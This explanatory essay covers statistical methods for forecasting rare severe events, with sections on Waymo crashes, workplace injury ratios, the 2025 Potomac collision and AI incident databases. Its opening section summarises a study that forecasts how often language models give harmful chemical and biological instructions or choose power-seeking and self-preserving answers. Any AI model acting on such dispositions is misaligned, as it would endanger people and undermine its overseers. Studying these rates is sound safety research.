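A different approach uses the largest values in a sample to predict larger ones. It relies on *extreme-value theory*, which shows that under fairly general conditions the upper ends of very different distributions take one of three shapes. If the ten highest values in a sample follow one of these shapes, an analyst can extend the curve to values too rare to have appeared.

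*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied this to language models. A developer might test 1,000 prompts and see no harmful answer. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of prompts could still produce one, or 300 in 100,000. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, learned more from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer.

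A language model's answers vary, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*, $q$. They estimated it by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text. They then converted it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

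$$\ln S(\psi) = c - k\psi$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$, and $c$ and $k$ describe the fitted line. Setting $S(\psi)$ to 1 in 100,000 and solving for $\psi$ gives the score to expect from the worst of about 100,000 prompts.

The line implies that $-\ln q$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst prompt in 10,000 would succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

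To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, then checked those forecasts against samples of 10,000 to 90,000.

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. But the misses could be very large, since the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That difference is probably its main practical advantage, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

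A second experiment used 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those a company might write for a health assistant, and measured how often the model then chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for questions on which no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, and these are the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does on real tasks.

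Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while companies process billions of prompts. They drew the small and large samples from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers look for prompts unlike any that the developer tried. In some experiments, the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it contained a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. This check would have missed a recipe given in other words, which would have lowered the forecast.

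### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Driverless cars suit these methods because their exposure is known almost exactly. By June 2026, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
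|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. With only three serious crashes, luck could have played a small part. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right.

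The share of injury crashes that were minor would have hidden most of this difference. About 98% of Waymo's injury crashes were not serious, compared with about 94% of human drivers' injury crashes. Both shares are high, yet the human rate of serious crashes was nearly 20 times Waymo's.

The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo chose the method, though it publishes the data and has described the method in peer-reviewed papers. It adjusts the injury figures for human drivers upwards to account for crashes not reported to the police, so the 82% depends partly on a national estimate. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes. It also leaves a crash out of its own serious category if it can't obtain the police report in time, so its detection probability there is below 100%. Adding three missed crashes to that category would still leave a reduction of about 90%.

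The results have stayed stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes.

Deaths are another matter. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Over Waymo's miles, that comes to:

$$271.3 \text{ million} \times \frac{1.34}{100 \text{ million}} \approx 3.6 \text{ deaths}$$

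This benchmark is rough because it is a national average that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo advises against using national averages because risk varies so much from place to place.

It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo's record includes any crash in which one of its cars was hit, so a fair comparison would count a death once for every vehicle in the crash. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If that also holds for fatal crashes, the expected number rises from 3.6 to about 6.5.

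Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. But its serious category includes deaths, so the comparison can contain at most about three fatal crashes. The next table shows how likely each result would be if Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers. It treats each death as a separate crash.

| Fatal crashes in Waymo's record | Chance of so few if 3.6 expected | Chance of so few if 6.5 expected |
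|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 11% |

If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, that would be fairly good evidence that they kill people less often than human drivers do. Three fatal crashes would be consistent with no improvement. With one or two, the conclusion would depend on the benchmark, so Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to settle the question.

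More driving will help, and safer cars will need less of it. A company with no deaths needs about 224 million miles before the rule of three puts the upper limit on its death rate below the national rate for human drivers. If its true rate is 80% lower than the human rate, it would need about 370 million miles, over which it would typically have one death where human drivers would have five. If its true rate is only half the human rate, it would need about 900 million miles.

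Applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths assumes that deaths make up the same fraction of serious crashes for both kinds of driver, which the data from the miles driven so far haven't established. As further evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test whether the software avoids fatal mistakes that people made, but they can't include mistakes that only software would make.

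The calculations also assume that crashes happen independently. Human drivers make their errors separately, but Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update could introduce the same error into thousands of cars on the same day. Many of the 271.3 million miles were driven on earlier versions of the software, so they provide little evidence about the chance of such a fault. If one occurred, it could cause a cluster of deaths that the average from earlier years would not have predicted.

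## Judging what minor events say about severe ones

Severe events are often too rare to track, so safety managers look to minor ones for warning. They usually assume that the two rise and fall together, so that a factory that prevents cut fingers and near misses also prevents deaths. If that assumption is wrong, the factory can spend years reducing minor events and improving its figures without making deaths less likely.

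### Heinrich's ratio

The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied an insurance company's accident records and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. By that ratio, 99.7% of accidents cause no major injury. Safety trainers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the one major injury at the top.

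Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because, as Rebbitt (2014) explains in *Pyramid Power*, Heinrich's data are not available and his definitions of minor and serious injuries are unclear. Later studies found other ratios. In 1969 Bird and Germain reported ten minor injuries and 600 harmless incidents for each major injury. British data that Rebbitt reproduces show 48 non-injury events per reportable injury in food manufacture and 3,569 in construction. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in what each study counted, since a near miss has no natural definition.

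Heinrich also held that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. In his 1950 edition, he added that repeated harmless accidents inevitably lead to a major one. Many readers took this to mean that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that severe injuries are rarer than minor ones. The predictive claim is that a given percentage cut in minor injuries brings the same percentage cut in severe ones. If $M$ is the number of minor events and $S$ the number of severe ones, both claims can use the same equation:

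$$S = rM$$

The descriptive claim is only that $r$, the ratio of severe events to minor ones, is small. The predictive claim is that $r$ stays the same when somebody reduces $M$, the number of minor events, so severe events fall in proportion. The predictive claim doesn't follow from the descriptive one. For example, a town has far more colds than heart attacks, but curing the colds wouldn't prevent the heart attacks.

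### Injury rates that fell faster than death rates

In the United States, deaths at work fell more slowly than minor injuries. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that the rate of non-fatal recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, fell by 51% over 15 years while the death rate fell by 25.5%. The number of recorded injuries per death therefore dropped by about a third instead of staying fixed.

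Poor injury reporting may explain part of that gap. Rebbitt cites researchers who blame it, and an employer can leave a sprained wrist out of the log far more easily than a death.

The same article describes a study of causes, rather than trends, at seven multinationals, including Shell, ExxonMobil and Maersk. The companies were clients of BST, the firm Krause wrote his summary for. They supplied 1,028 descriptions of deaths, injuries and near misses from 2008 and 2009. Researchers judged that 21% of the reported cases had killed or seriously injured someone, or could realistically have done so if repeated. The share of non-serious injuries with that potential ranged from 10% to 36% across the companies.

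The researchers then compared the causes of 55 high-potential cases with those of 35 low-potential ones. Breakdowns in lifesaving rules, such as those for working at height, caused 42% of the high-potential cases and none of the low-potential ones. Human factors unconnected to those rules caused 11% of the high-potential cases and 74% of the low-potential ones, so a campaign against everyday carelessness would have missed most of the cases that could have killed someone.

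This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers sorted the cases by looking for dangerous situations in the descriptions, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat. Their statistical model classified 78% of 457 cases correctly, but labeling every case high-potential would have been correct for 70%. The 21% is probably too high for ordinary injury logs, because the study left out strains and similar injuries, few of which could have killed anyone.

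### Whether minor events identify dangerous workplaces

Deaths might still be more likely in places with many minor events, even if cutting minor events doesn't cut deaths in proportion. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested this on 27,446 American mines from 2000 through 2012. They used each mine's events in one year to predict whether anybody would die there the next year. A death occurred in 668 of the mine-years (one mine observed for one year).

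For each kind of event, the table gives the odds ratio, the factor by which one additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year. Deaths were so rare that odds and probability are almost the same here.

| One more of these events | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
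| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the middle column, more events of any kind went with more deaths. This is weaker support for Heinrich than it seems, because large mines have more of everything. After Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other kinds of event, disabling injuries and events that hurt nobody still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not.

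Harmless events predict deaths better than injuries do, probably because the reporting thresholds differ. Mines must report any injury beyond first aid, but they must report a harmless event only if it belongs to a short list of dangerous kinds, such as explosions, hoist failures and unplanned roof falls. About 75% of the harmless events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, any of which could have killed a miner standing underneath.

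Because of the same threshold, the mines reported only 22,140 events without injury but about 147,000 injuries without permanent disability, the reverse of the triangle's pattern. Even the descriptive claim that less severe events are more numerous can fail if the rules keep most near misses out of the record.

Yorio and Moore conclude that fewer minor events should mean fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. Their data don't quite establish that, because the model doesn't account for the type of mine. Nearly three-quarters of the mines were stone, sand or gravel operations, many of which have no roof that could fall, so some of the association may reflect the difference between underground mines and open pits.

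Two other studies found no useful link between minor events and deaths. One of them, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), examined 15 years of monthly data from ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. The study attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in this rate to chance and found no association between the rate and deaths.

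Worked examples show how much chance can affect injury rates. A company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.0. A larger company with 24 injuries in six million hours has a rate of 0.8 and an interval of 0.5 to 1.2, most of which lies within the smaller company's. A client who hires the larger company because its rate is lower may be rewarding luck. To state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year.

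So much noise also weakens the finding about deaths. Suppose only 3% of the variation in the injury rate reflects real differences in danger. Its correlation with deaths then can't exceed the square root of 0.03, or 0.17, even if the real risks of injury and death move together perfectly. Since deaths are noisy too, the observed correlation would be lower still. Hallowell and colleagues have shown that a company can't use its injury rate to track its risk of deaths, but not that the two risks are unrelated.

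The airline evidence has a similar problem. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang studied major American airlines from January 1990 through March 1996 in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). They compared each airline's rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die.

| Non-fatal events | Correlation with passenger death risk |
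|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more non-fatal events had slightly lower death risks, and the relationship was strongest for the most serious events. Heinrich's followers would expect the opposite. But the direction means little with only ten airlines, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant.

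Barnett and Wang also found that chance could explain the differences in death risk among the largest airlines. USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on other large airlines from 1987 through 1996, but about one-fifth the risk of those passengers in the previous ten years. If these airlines were about equally safe, there was no real difference in death risk for minor events to predict. The study gives passengers good reason not to choose an airline by its incident rate, but it doesn't show that incidents are harmless.

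### The Texas City explosion

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and killed 15 people. Krause lists Texas City among several disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates.

This could hardly have been predicted from an injury rate, because the rate counts only events in which somebody gets hurt. A tower can overfill, a gauge can stick and a relief valve can open many times without adding to the injury log, until one day the vapour ignites and injures someone. Engineers call such dangers process hazards, to distinguish them from the personal hazards, such as wet floors and sharp edges, that cause most recorded injuries.

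The two kinds of hazard also need different remedies. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls but have no effect on the level of liquid in a tower, which depends on working instruments and careful start-up procedures. A manager could halve the injury rate without improving the instruments or the procedures. To monitor process hazards, a refinery would have to count events such as alarms out of service and vessels filled beyond their safe limit.

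Krause lists only sites that had disasters, and plenty of refineries with low injury rates have never exploded, so his list doesn't show that a low injury rate is a bad sign. The seven-company study doesn't provide evidence either way, because its researchers deliberately left out fires and explosions that killed several people.

### Ratios within one type of hazard

The ratio of minor to severe events is an average over hazards that differ enormously. Suppose a site records 1,000 minor injuries a year from two sources. Strains and cuts cause 900 of them and lead to one severe injury per 9,000 minor ones. Falls from height and vehicle accidents cause the other 100 and lead to one severe injury per 50 minor ones. The site can expect 2.1 severe injuries a year. It has the money for one campaign:

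| | Minor injuries | Severe injuries expected | Change in minor | Change in severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2.1 | | |
| Halve strains and cuts | 550 | 2.05 | −45% | −2% |
| Halve falls and vehicle accidents | 950 | 1.1 | −5% | −48% |

Within each source of injury, minor and severe injuries fall in exact proportion, as Heinrich's followers predicted, but they don't when injuries are totaled across all sources. A manager who earns a bonus for reducing total injuries will choose the campaign against strains and cuts, which prevents one severe injury every 20 years.

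This explains most of the disagreement between the studies. Yorio and Moore compared mines that differ greatly in danger, and the harmless events in their data were mostly of a kind that can kill. The construction companies' injury rates combine different hazards and are almost entirely noise, while the large airlines were probably too similar to rank. Minor events are informative about severe ones if both come from the same hazard and the sites differ in how dangerous they are.

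None of these studies directly tested whether reducing the minor events from one hazard also reduces the severe ones. Even for a single hazard, the ratio of severe to minor events could change. Safety harnesses save people who slip from a roof without making them slip less often, so deaths per slip fall. If a builder switches from houses to towers, deaths per slip rise.

Research is also divided on whether minor and severe events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes for both and a study of workplace accidents that found distinct ones.

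### Grading by what could have happened

If only some minor events indicate a risk of death, analysts can identify them by grading each event by its potential severity. They judge the worst outcome that could credibly have followed and count the barriers that remained to prevent it.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* gives the example of two workers with broken feet. One stepped on a rock in the car park, and a forklift drove over the other's foot. The two cases count the same in the official American injury log. But the forklift could easily have killed the worker, so someone grading cases by potential severity would rank that one near the top.

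Answering the question about barriers requires knowing whether they would have worked. In another of the article's examples, a worker on a scaffold 30 feet up is replacing a valve. The scaffold has a railing, and the worker wears a harness. But the railing is poorly secured, and the harness is attached to a cable tray that can't hold a person's weight. The worker trips, breaks through the railing and falls to the ground.

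If the railing had held, the worker would have been unhurt, and a grader relying on the paperwork would have counted the harness as a remaining barrier, even though it would not have stopped a fall. The company's other crews also routinely tied themselves to improvised anchor points, so an inspector who properly checked one harmless stumble could have found a danger to everyone working at height.

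Potential severity is harder to grade consistently than actual harm, because people can always imagine something worse. Almost any stumble could kill with enough bad luck, and if every event is graded as potentially fatal, the grade is useless. Under a workable rule, graders may assume only one or two plausible changes to what happened, such as a person standing a metre to the left, and must record them.

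The seven-company researchers used written decision rules and report that graders agreed on more than 90% of cases. If each grader rated 21% of cases as high-potential, chance alone would produce 67% agreement. At 90% agreement, kappa would be about 0.70, which is respectable but leaves many borderline cases.

### Accident sequence precursors

Nuclear regulators can replace some of this judgement with calculation. The NRC's accident sequence precursor programme estimates how likely core damage was during an actual reactor event, given what had already gone wrong. Analysts start with an event tree for the plant, mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave the rest at its usual reliability and recalculate.

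The hypothetical reactor from the previous section can illustrate the method. As before, it loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two generators has a 1% chance of failing, and the crew's attempt to restore power has a 5% chance of failing. The failures have no shared causes, such as floods.

| Event | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails with both generators ready | 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 | 1 in 200,000 |
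| Outside power fails with one generator under repair | 1/100 × 1/20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Outside power fails and neither generator starts | 1/20 | 1 in 20 |
| One generator is broken for a month, but outside power holds | 1/240 × 1/100 × 1/20 | 1 in 480,000 |

The 1/240 in the last row is the chance of losing outside power during that month. For a fault like this, analysts also subtract the risk the plant would have run without it, which is negligible here.

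The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. All four events count as precursors, but only the power failure in which neither generator started is a significant precursor. A scale of actual harm would put all four in the lowest grade because nobody gets hurt in any of them. Yet that power failure carries as much risk as 10,000 power failures with both generators ready.

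The NRC's colour grades are also based on added risk, but they apply to companies' lapses. The precursor programme assesses the event itself, so it can include a storm or a hidden defect that nobody could have foreseen.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the event tree, which can leave out routes to disaster, and it can't cover a fault that no one has discovered. The method also works only where engineers understand the system well enough to give each barrier a failure rate, which is true of few workplaces.

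### The 2025 collision over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

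The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river that had a ceiling of 200 feet and crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. Even a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent, and the gap was smaller over the water.

*The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the minutes before the collision. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once, and had asked the jet to switch to runway 33. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to that runway, but they didn't hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. The helicopter's instructor pilot replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, a procedure called visual separation, and the controller agreed.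 It was dark, and five airplanes were approaching from the south, so the crew may have been watching the wrong one.

About 20 seconds before the collision, after a conflict alert on his radar display, the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they saw the jet. He told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked the words. The instructor again reported the jet in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

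The jet's collision-avoidance system had warned its pilots of nearby traffic about 20 seconds earlier. At higher altitudes it would also have issued commands to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those commands below 900 feet to prevent false alarms.

NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), covers 944,179 commercial flight operations at the airport from October 2021 through December 2024, before the collision. Radar data showed that an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

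The very close encounters made up 0.6% of the total, and the other 99.4% were minor. Very close encounters occurred in 0.009% of all operations, or about one in 11,000. The NTSB's table lists 0.004%, which appears to be an error.

#### What the encounters could have shown

There was no collision in those 39 months. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision could still have been as high as 3 in 85 per very close encounter, or 3 in 15,214 per encounter of any kind. Both limits equal one collision every 13 months, because the number of encounters cancels out. A longer period without a collision would lower that monthly limit, but including encounters at greater distances would not.

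Measuring how close the aircraft came helps more. Another radar analysis of helicopters on Route 4 and its northern continuation, Route 1, found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet from January 2018 through February 2025. Halving the distance therefore cut the number by a factor of 11.7. If each further halving cut the number by the same factor, aircraft would come within 50 feet of each other, close enough to touch, about once in 52 years.

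That forecast assumes that crews keep avoiding each other equally well at every distance. If a crew hasn't seen the other aircraft, only geometry matters, and halving the distance cuts the number of encounters to about a quarter. Applying that to the last 500 feet gives one encounter within 50 feet every 18 months. We can't tell from two counts which forecast is more accurate, and neither is good enough to base policy on. But the calculation takes a few minutes, and either result would have been a reason to examine the route.

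The encounters also resembled a collision more than cuts and strains resemble a refinery explosion. They happened on the same flight paths, 96% of them while the airliner was arriving, and many probably relied on a pilot's eyesight. Two-thirds of the recorded cockpit collision-avoidance commands caused by helicopters came at night, and in more than half the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude. On the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft collided, 260 of 523 helicopter flights in 13 months exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

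European aviation's scheme for grading potential severity, which American officials don't use, would have rated some of these encounters well above the lowest severity. A near-collision with a jet carrying 64 people, in which a pilot sees the danger and turns away, scores 50 if the grader counts the collision-avoidance system as a remaining barrier. It scores 5,000 if the grader knows that the system gives no commands at that height and leaves it out. As with the harness on the scaffold, the grade depends on whether somebody checked that the barrier worked.

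#### Why nobody acted on them

The number of close encounters recorded depended on who was counting. The figures below are monthly averages for the area around the airport, over somewhat different periods.

| Event | Per month |
|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Traffic warning in an airliner's cockpit because of a helicopter | 111 |
| Airplane and helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
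| Automated risk report to air traffic officials, any aircraft | 24.3 |
| Collision-avoidance command to climb or descend, any cause | 15.3 |
| Airplane and helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 |
| Close call with a helicopter in airline pilots' voluntary reports | 1.5 |
| Near miss in the Army's reporting system | 0 |

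Close encounters had no standard definition, so officials had no agreed number to watch. Price, who heads the NTSB's safety data group, says in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that early and later estimates conflicted and that the board formed the group to resolve the conflict.

FlightGlobal quoted Homendy in March 2025 as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report attributes the 15,214 encounters to radar. The averages of 65.6 and 5.6 a month correspond to 62 months of data, although the stated period is 86 months, so some months are presumably missing. Spread over all 86 months, the averages would be 47 and 4.

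The Army's zero is the most misleading figure in the table. Military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision. But the Army's near-miss system was voluntary and held only 24 events for the whole Army from October 2019 through February 2025. The Army also didn't monitor flight data for unsafe flying. A helicopter crew could set off an alarm in an airliner and never learn of it, because nobody had a routine duty to tell them.

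The collision-avoidance system gives no commands below 900 feet, so command counts would have missed every conflict at the height where the routes crossed near Washington. The area's lower command rate, 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally, would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a better tool. Its software calculated a risk score for each encounter from how close the aircraft were, how close they were going to get and how fast they were converging. The software, a form of potential-severity grading, flagged 874 encounters around the airport from June 2022 through May 2025. Human reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation was allowed, so an encounter could be dangerous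 without breaking one.

Before the accident, nobody could have said whether 390 encounters a month was unusual, because no one had counted them in the same way at other airports. But officials did have a plainer warning from 2013, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and later asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did neither, and rejected the markings on the grounds that "hotspots" referred to places on the ground.

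The FAA removed that section of the route from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of them, which would provide a basis for comparing each airport's count.

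## Reading counts of AI incidents

Investigators could count close encounters over the Potomac because radar had tracked every flight. Nobody keeps a comparable record of everyday AI use, so public counts of AI incidents depend mostly on what journalists have reported.

### Where the counts come from

The self-driving cases that Abraham and colleagues weighted came from the AI Incident Database, whose founders modeled it on aviation safety databases. People collect its entries by hand from the news and other media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part.

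The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the incidents in the database by cause and type of harm and to grade their severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600. Because the tracker and the database cover the same incidents, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that also draws on news reports. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. One AI-generated note classes the development of a defence technology as a hazard. Hazards haven't harmed anyone yet, so including them in a total raises the share of harmless events.

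All these collections reflect the biases of press coverage. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), they capture only a fraction of AI harms. They overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse ones.

### Six filters between an event and the count

An event can drop out at six points before it reaches a public count. Nobody has followed a sample of AI failures through all six, so the last column is an informed guess.

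| Filter | How an event drops out | Grades it mostly removes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody notices that anything went wrong | Minor errors, but also severe harm that builds up slowly |
| Attribution | People notice the harm but don't connect it to AI | Any grade, especially harm with several causes |
| Recording | Nobody writes it down | Minor |
| Disclosure | The record stays inside the company | Minor and moderate, since injuries and lawsuits bring many severe cases into the open |
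| Capture | No editor finds the story | Minor, and any grade in places the international press ignores |
| Scope | The collection's definition excludes it | Near misses, if the definition requires actual harm |

Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study could include only detected incidents, so the software probably caught less than 62% of all incidents.

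Attribution can remove very severe events from a count. From 1999, the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. The harm was obvious, but for years the authorities blamed the victims instead of the software. Bajaj (2026) counts Horizon as an AI failure in *Evaluation Blindness*, but it was conventional accounting software, so many collections would leave it out under the scope filter anyway.

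Chatbots make attribution even harder. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried out reporting criteria on ten cases. They found that when someone comes to harm after months of conversations with a chatbot, it is impossible to determine, for any single interaction, whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) also treats uncertainty about the cause and severity of incidents as unavoidable.

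The count also depends on what editors happen to search for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database from May through July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because Atherton, an editor of the database, noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked back through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs. Most of the 15 involve fabricated political videos or images. If graders rate them as minor, one editor's research will have raised the share of minor incidents.

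Which reports the database counts as incidents depends on definitions that can change. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that didn't qualify for the database and proposes listing them separately as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

Most of the filters let severe events through more easily than minor ones. Suppose $m$ minor and $s$ severe events occur, and their chances of reaching the record are $c_m$ and $c_s$. Then on average:

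$$\frac{\text{recorded minor}}{\text{recorded severe}} = \frac{m}{s} \times \frac{c_m}{c_s}$$

In this invented example, two collections draw on the same million or so events:

| | Minor | Severe | Minor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| News database, which gets 1 in 5,000 minor events and 1 in 20 severe ones | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Court and regulatory files, which get 1 in 100,000 minor events and 1 in 25 severe ones | 10 | 40 | 20% |

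To work back from either collection to the true share, a reader would need the ratio $c_m/c_s$, which nobody has measured for AI.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that trends in the number of incidents are ambiguous too, because they also reflect changes in exposure and reporting. If use triples while recorded harm doubles, and reporting habits stay the same, harm per use has fallen by a third.

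### Two collections with opposite results

Real collections differ about as much as the invented ones. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, graded the severity of an early set of entries in the AI Incident Database by hand, with two of them grading each incident independently. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the grades of 99 incidents: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. Negligible and minor incidents make up 66% of the total, or 78% of the incidents with a clear grade.

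These grades mix actual and potential severity. "Minor" covers limited damage that occurred or nearly occurred. The annotators marked eight incidents as fatal but only six as "severe", although their definition of "severe" includes the death of a small number of people. Other fields cover 100 incidents, so one incident's grade is missing from the list. Even if that incident was graded "critical", the top grade, at least one fatal incident was graded below "severe" or had an unclear grade.

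Bajaj's collection gives the opposite impression. It contains 36 real failures of AI systems in use and 14 composites invented to illustrate types of failure with few public examples. Bajaj writes that 83% of incidents were critical or high in severity. The table gives 81% for the real ones, a difference of about one case.

The real cases come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, companies' accounts of their own failures and the technology press. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer who spots an invented case before filing leaves no court record, and there may be thousands of such lawyers for every one who ends up before a judge. Bajaj acknowledges that such sources leave out most low-severity failures.

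The severity grades are also less certain than they look, because Bajaj assigned them alone. A second annotator classified 20 of the cases and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all of them, but this agreement doesn't cover severity. The two collections use different severity scales, so a "medium" failure in one might be "minor" in the other.

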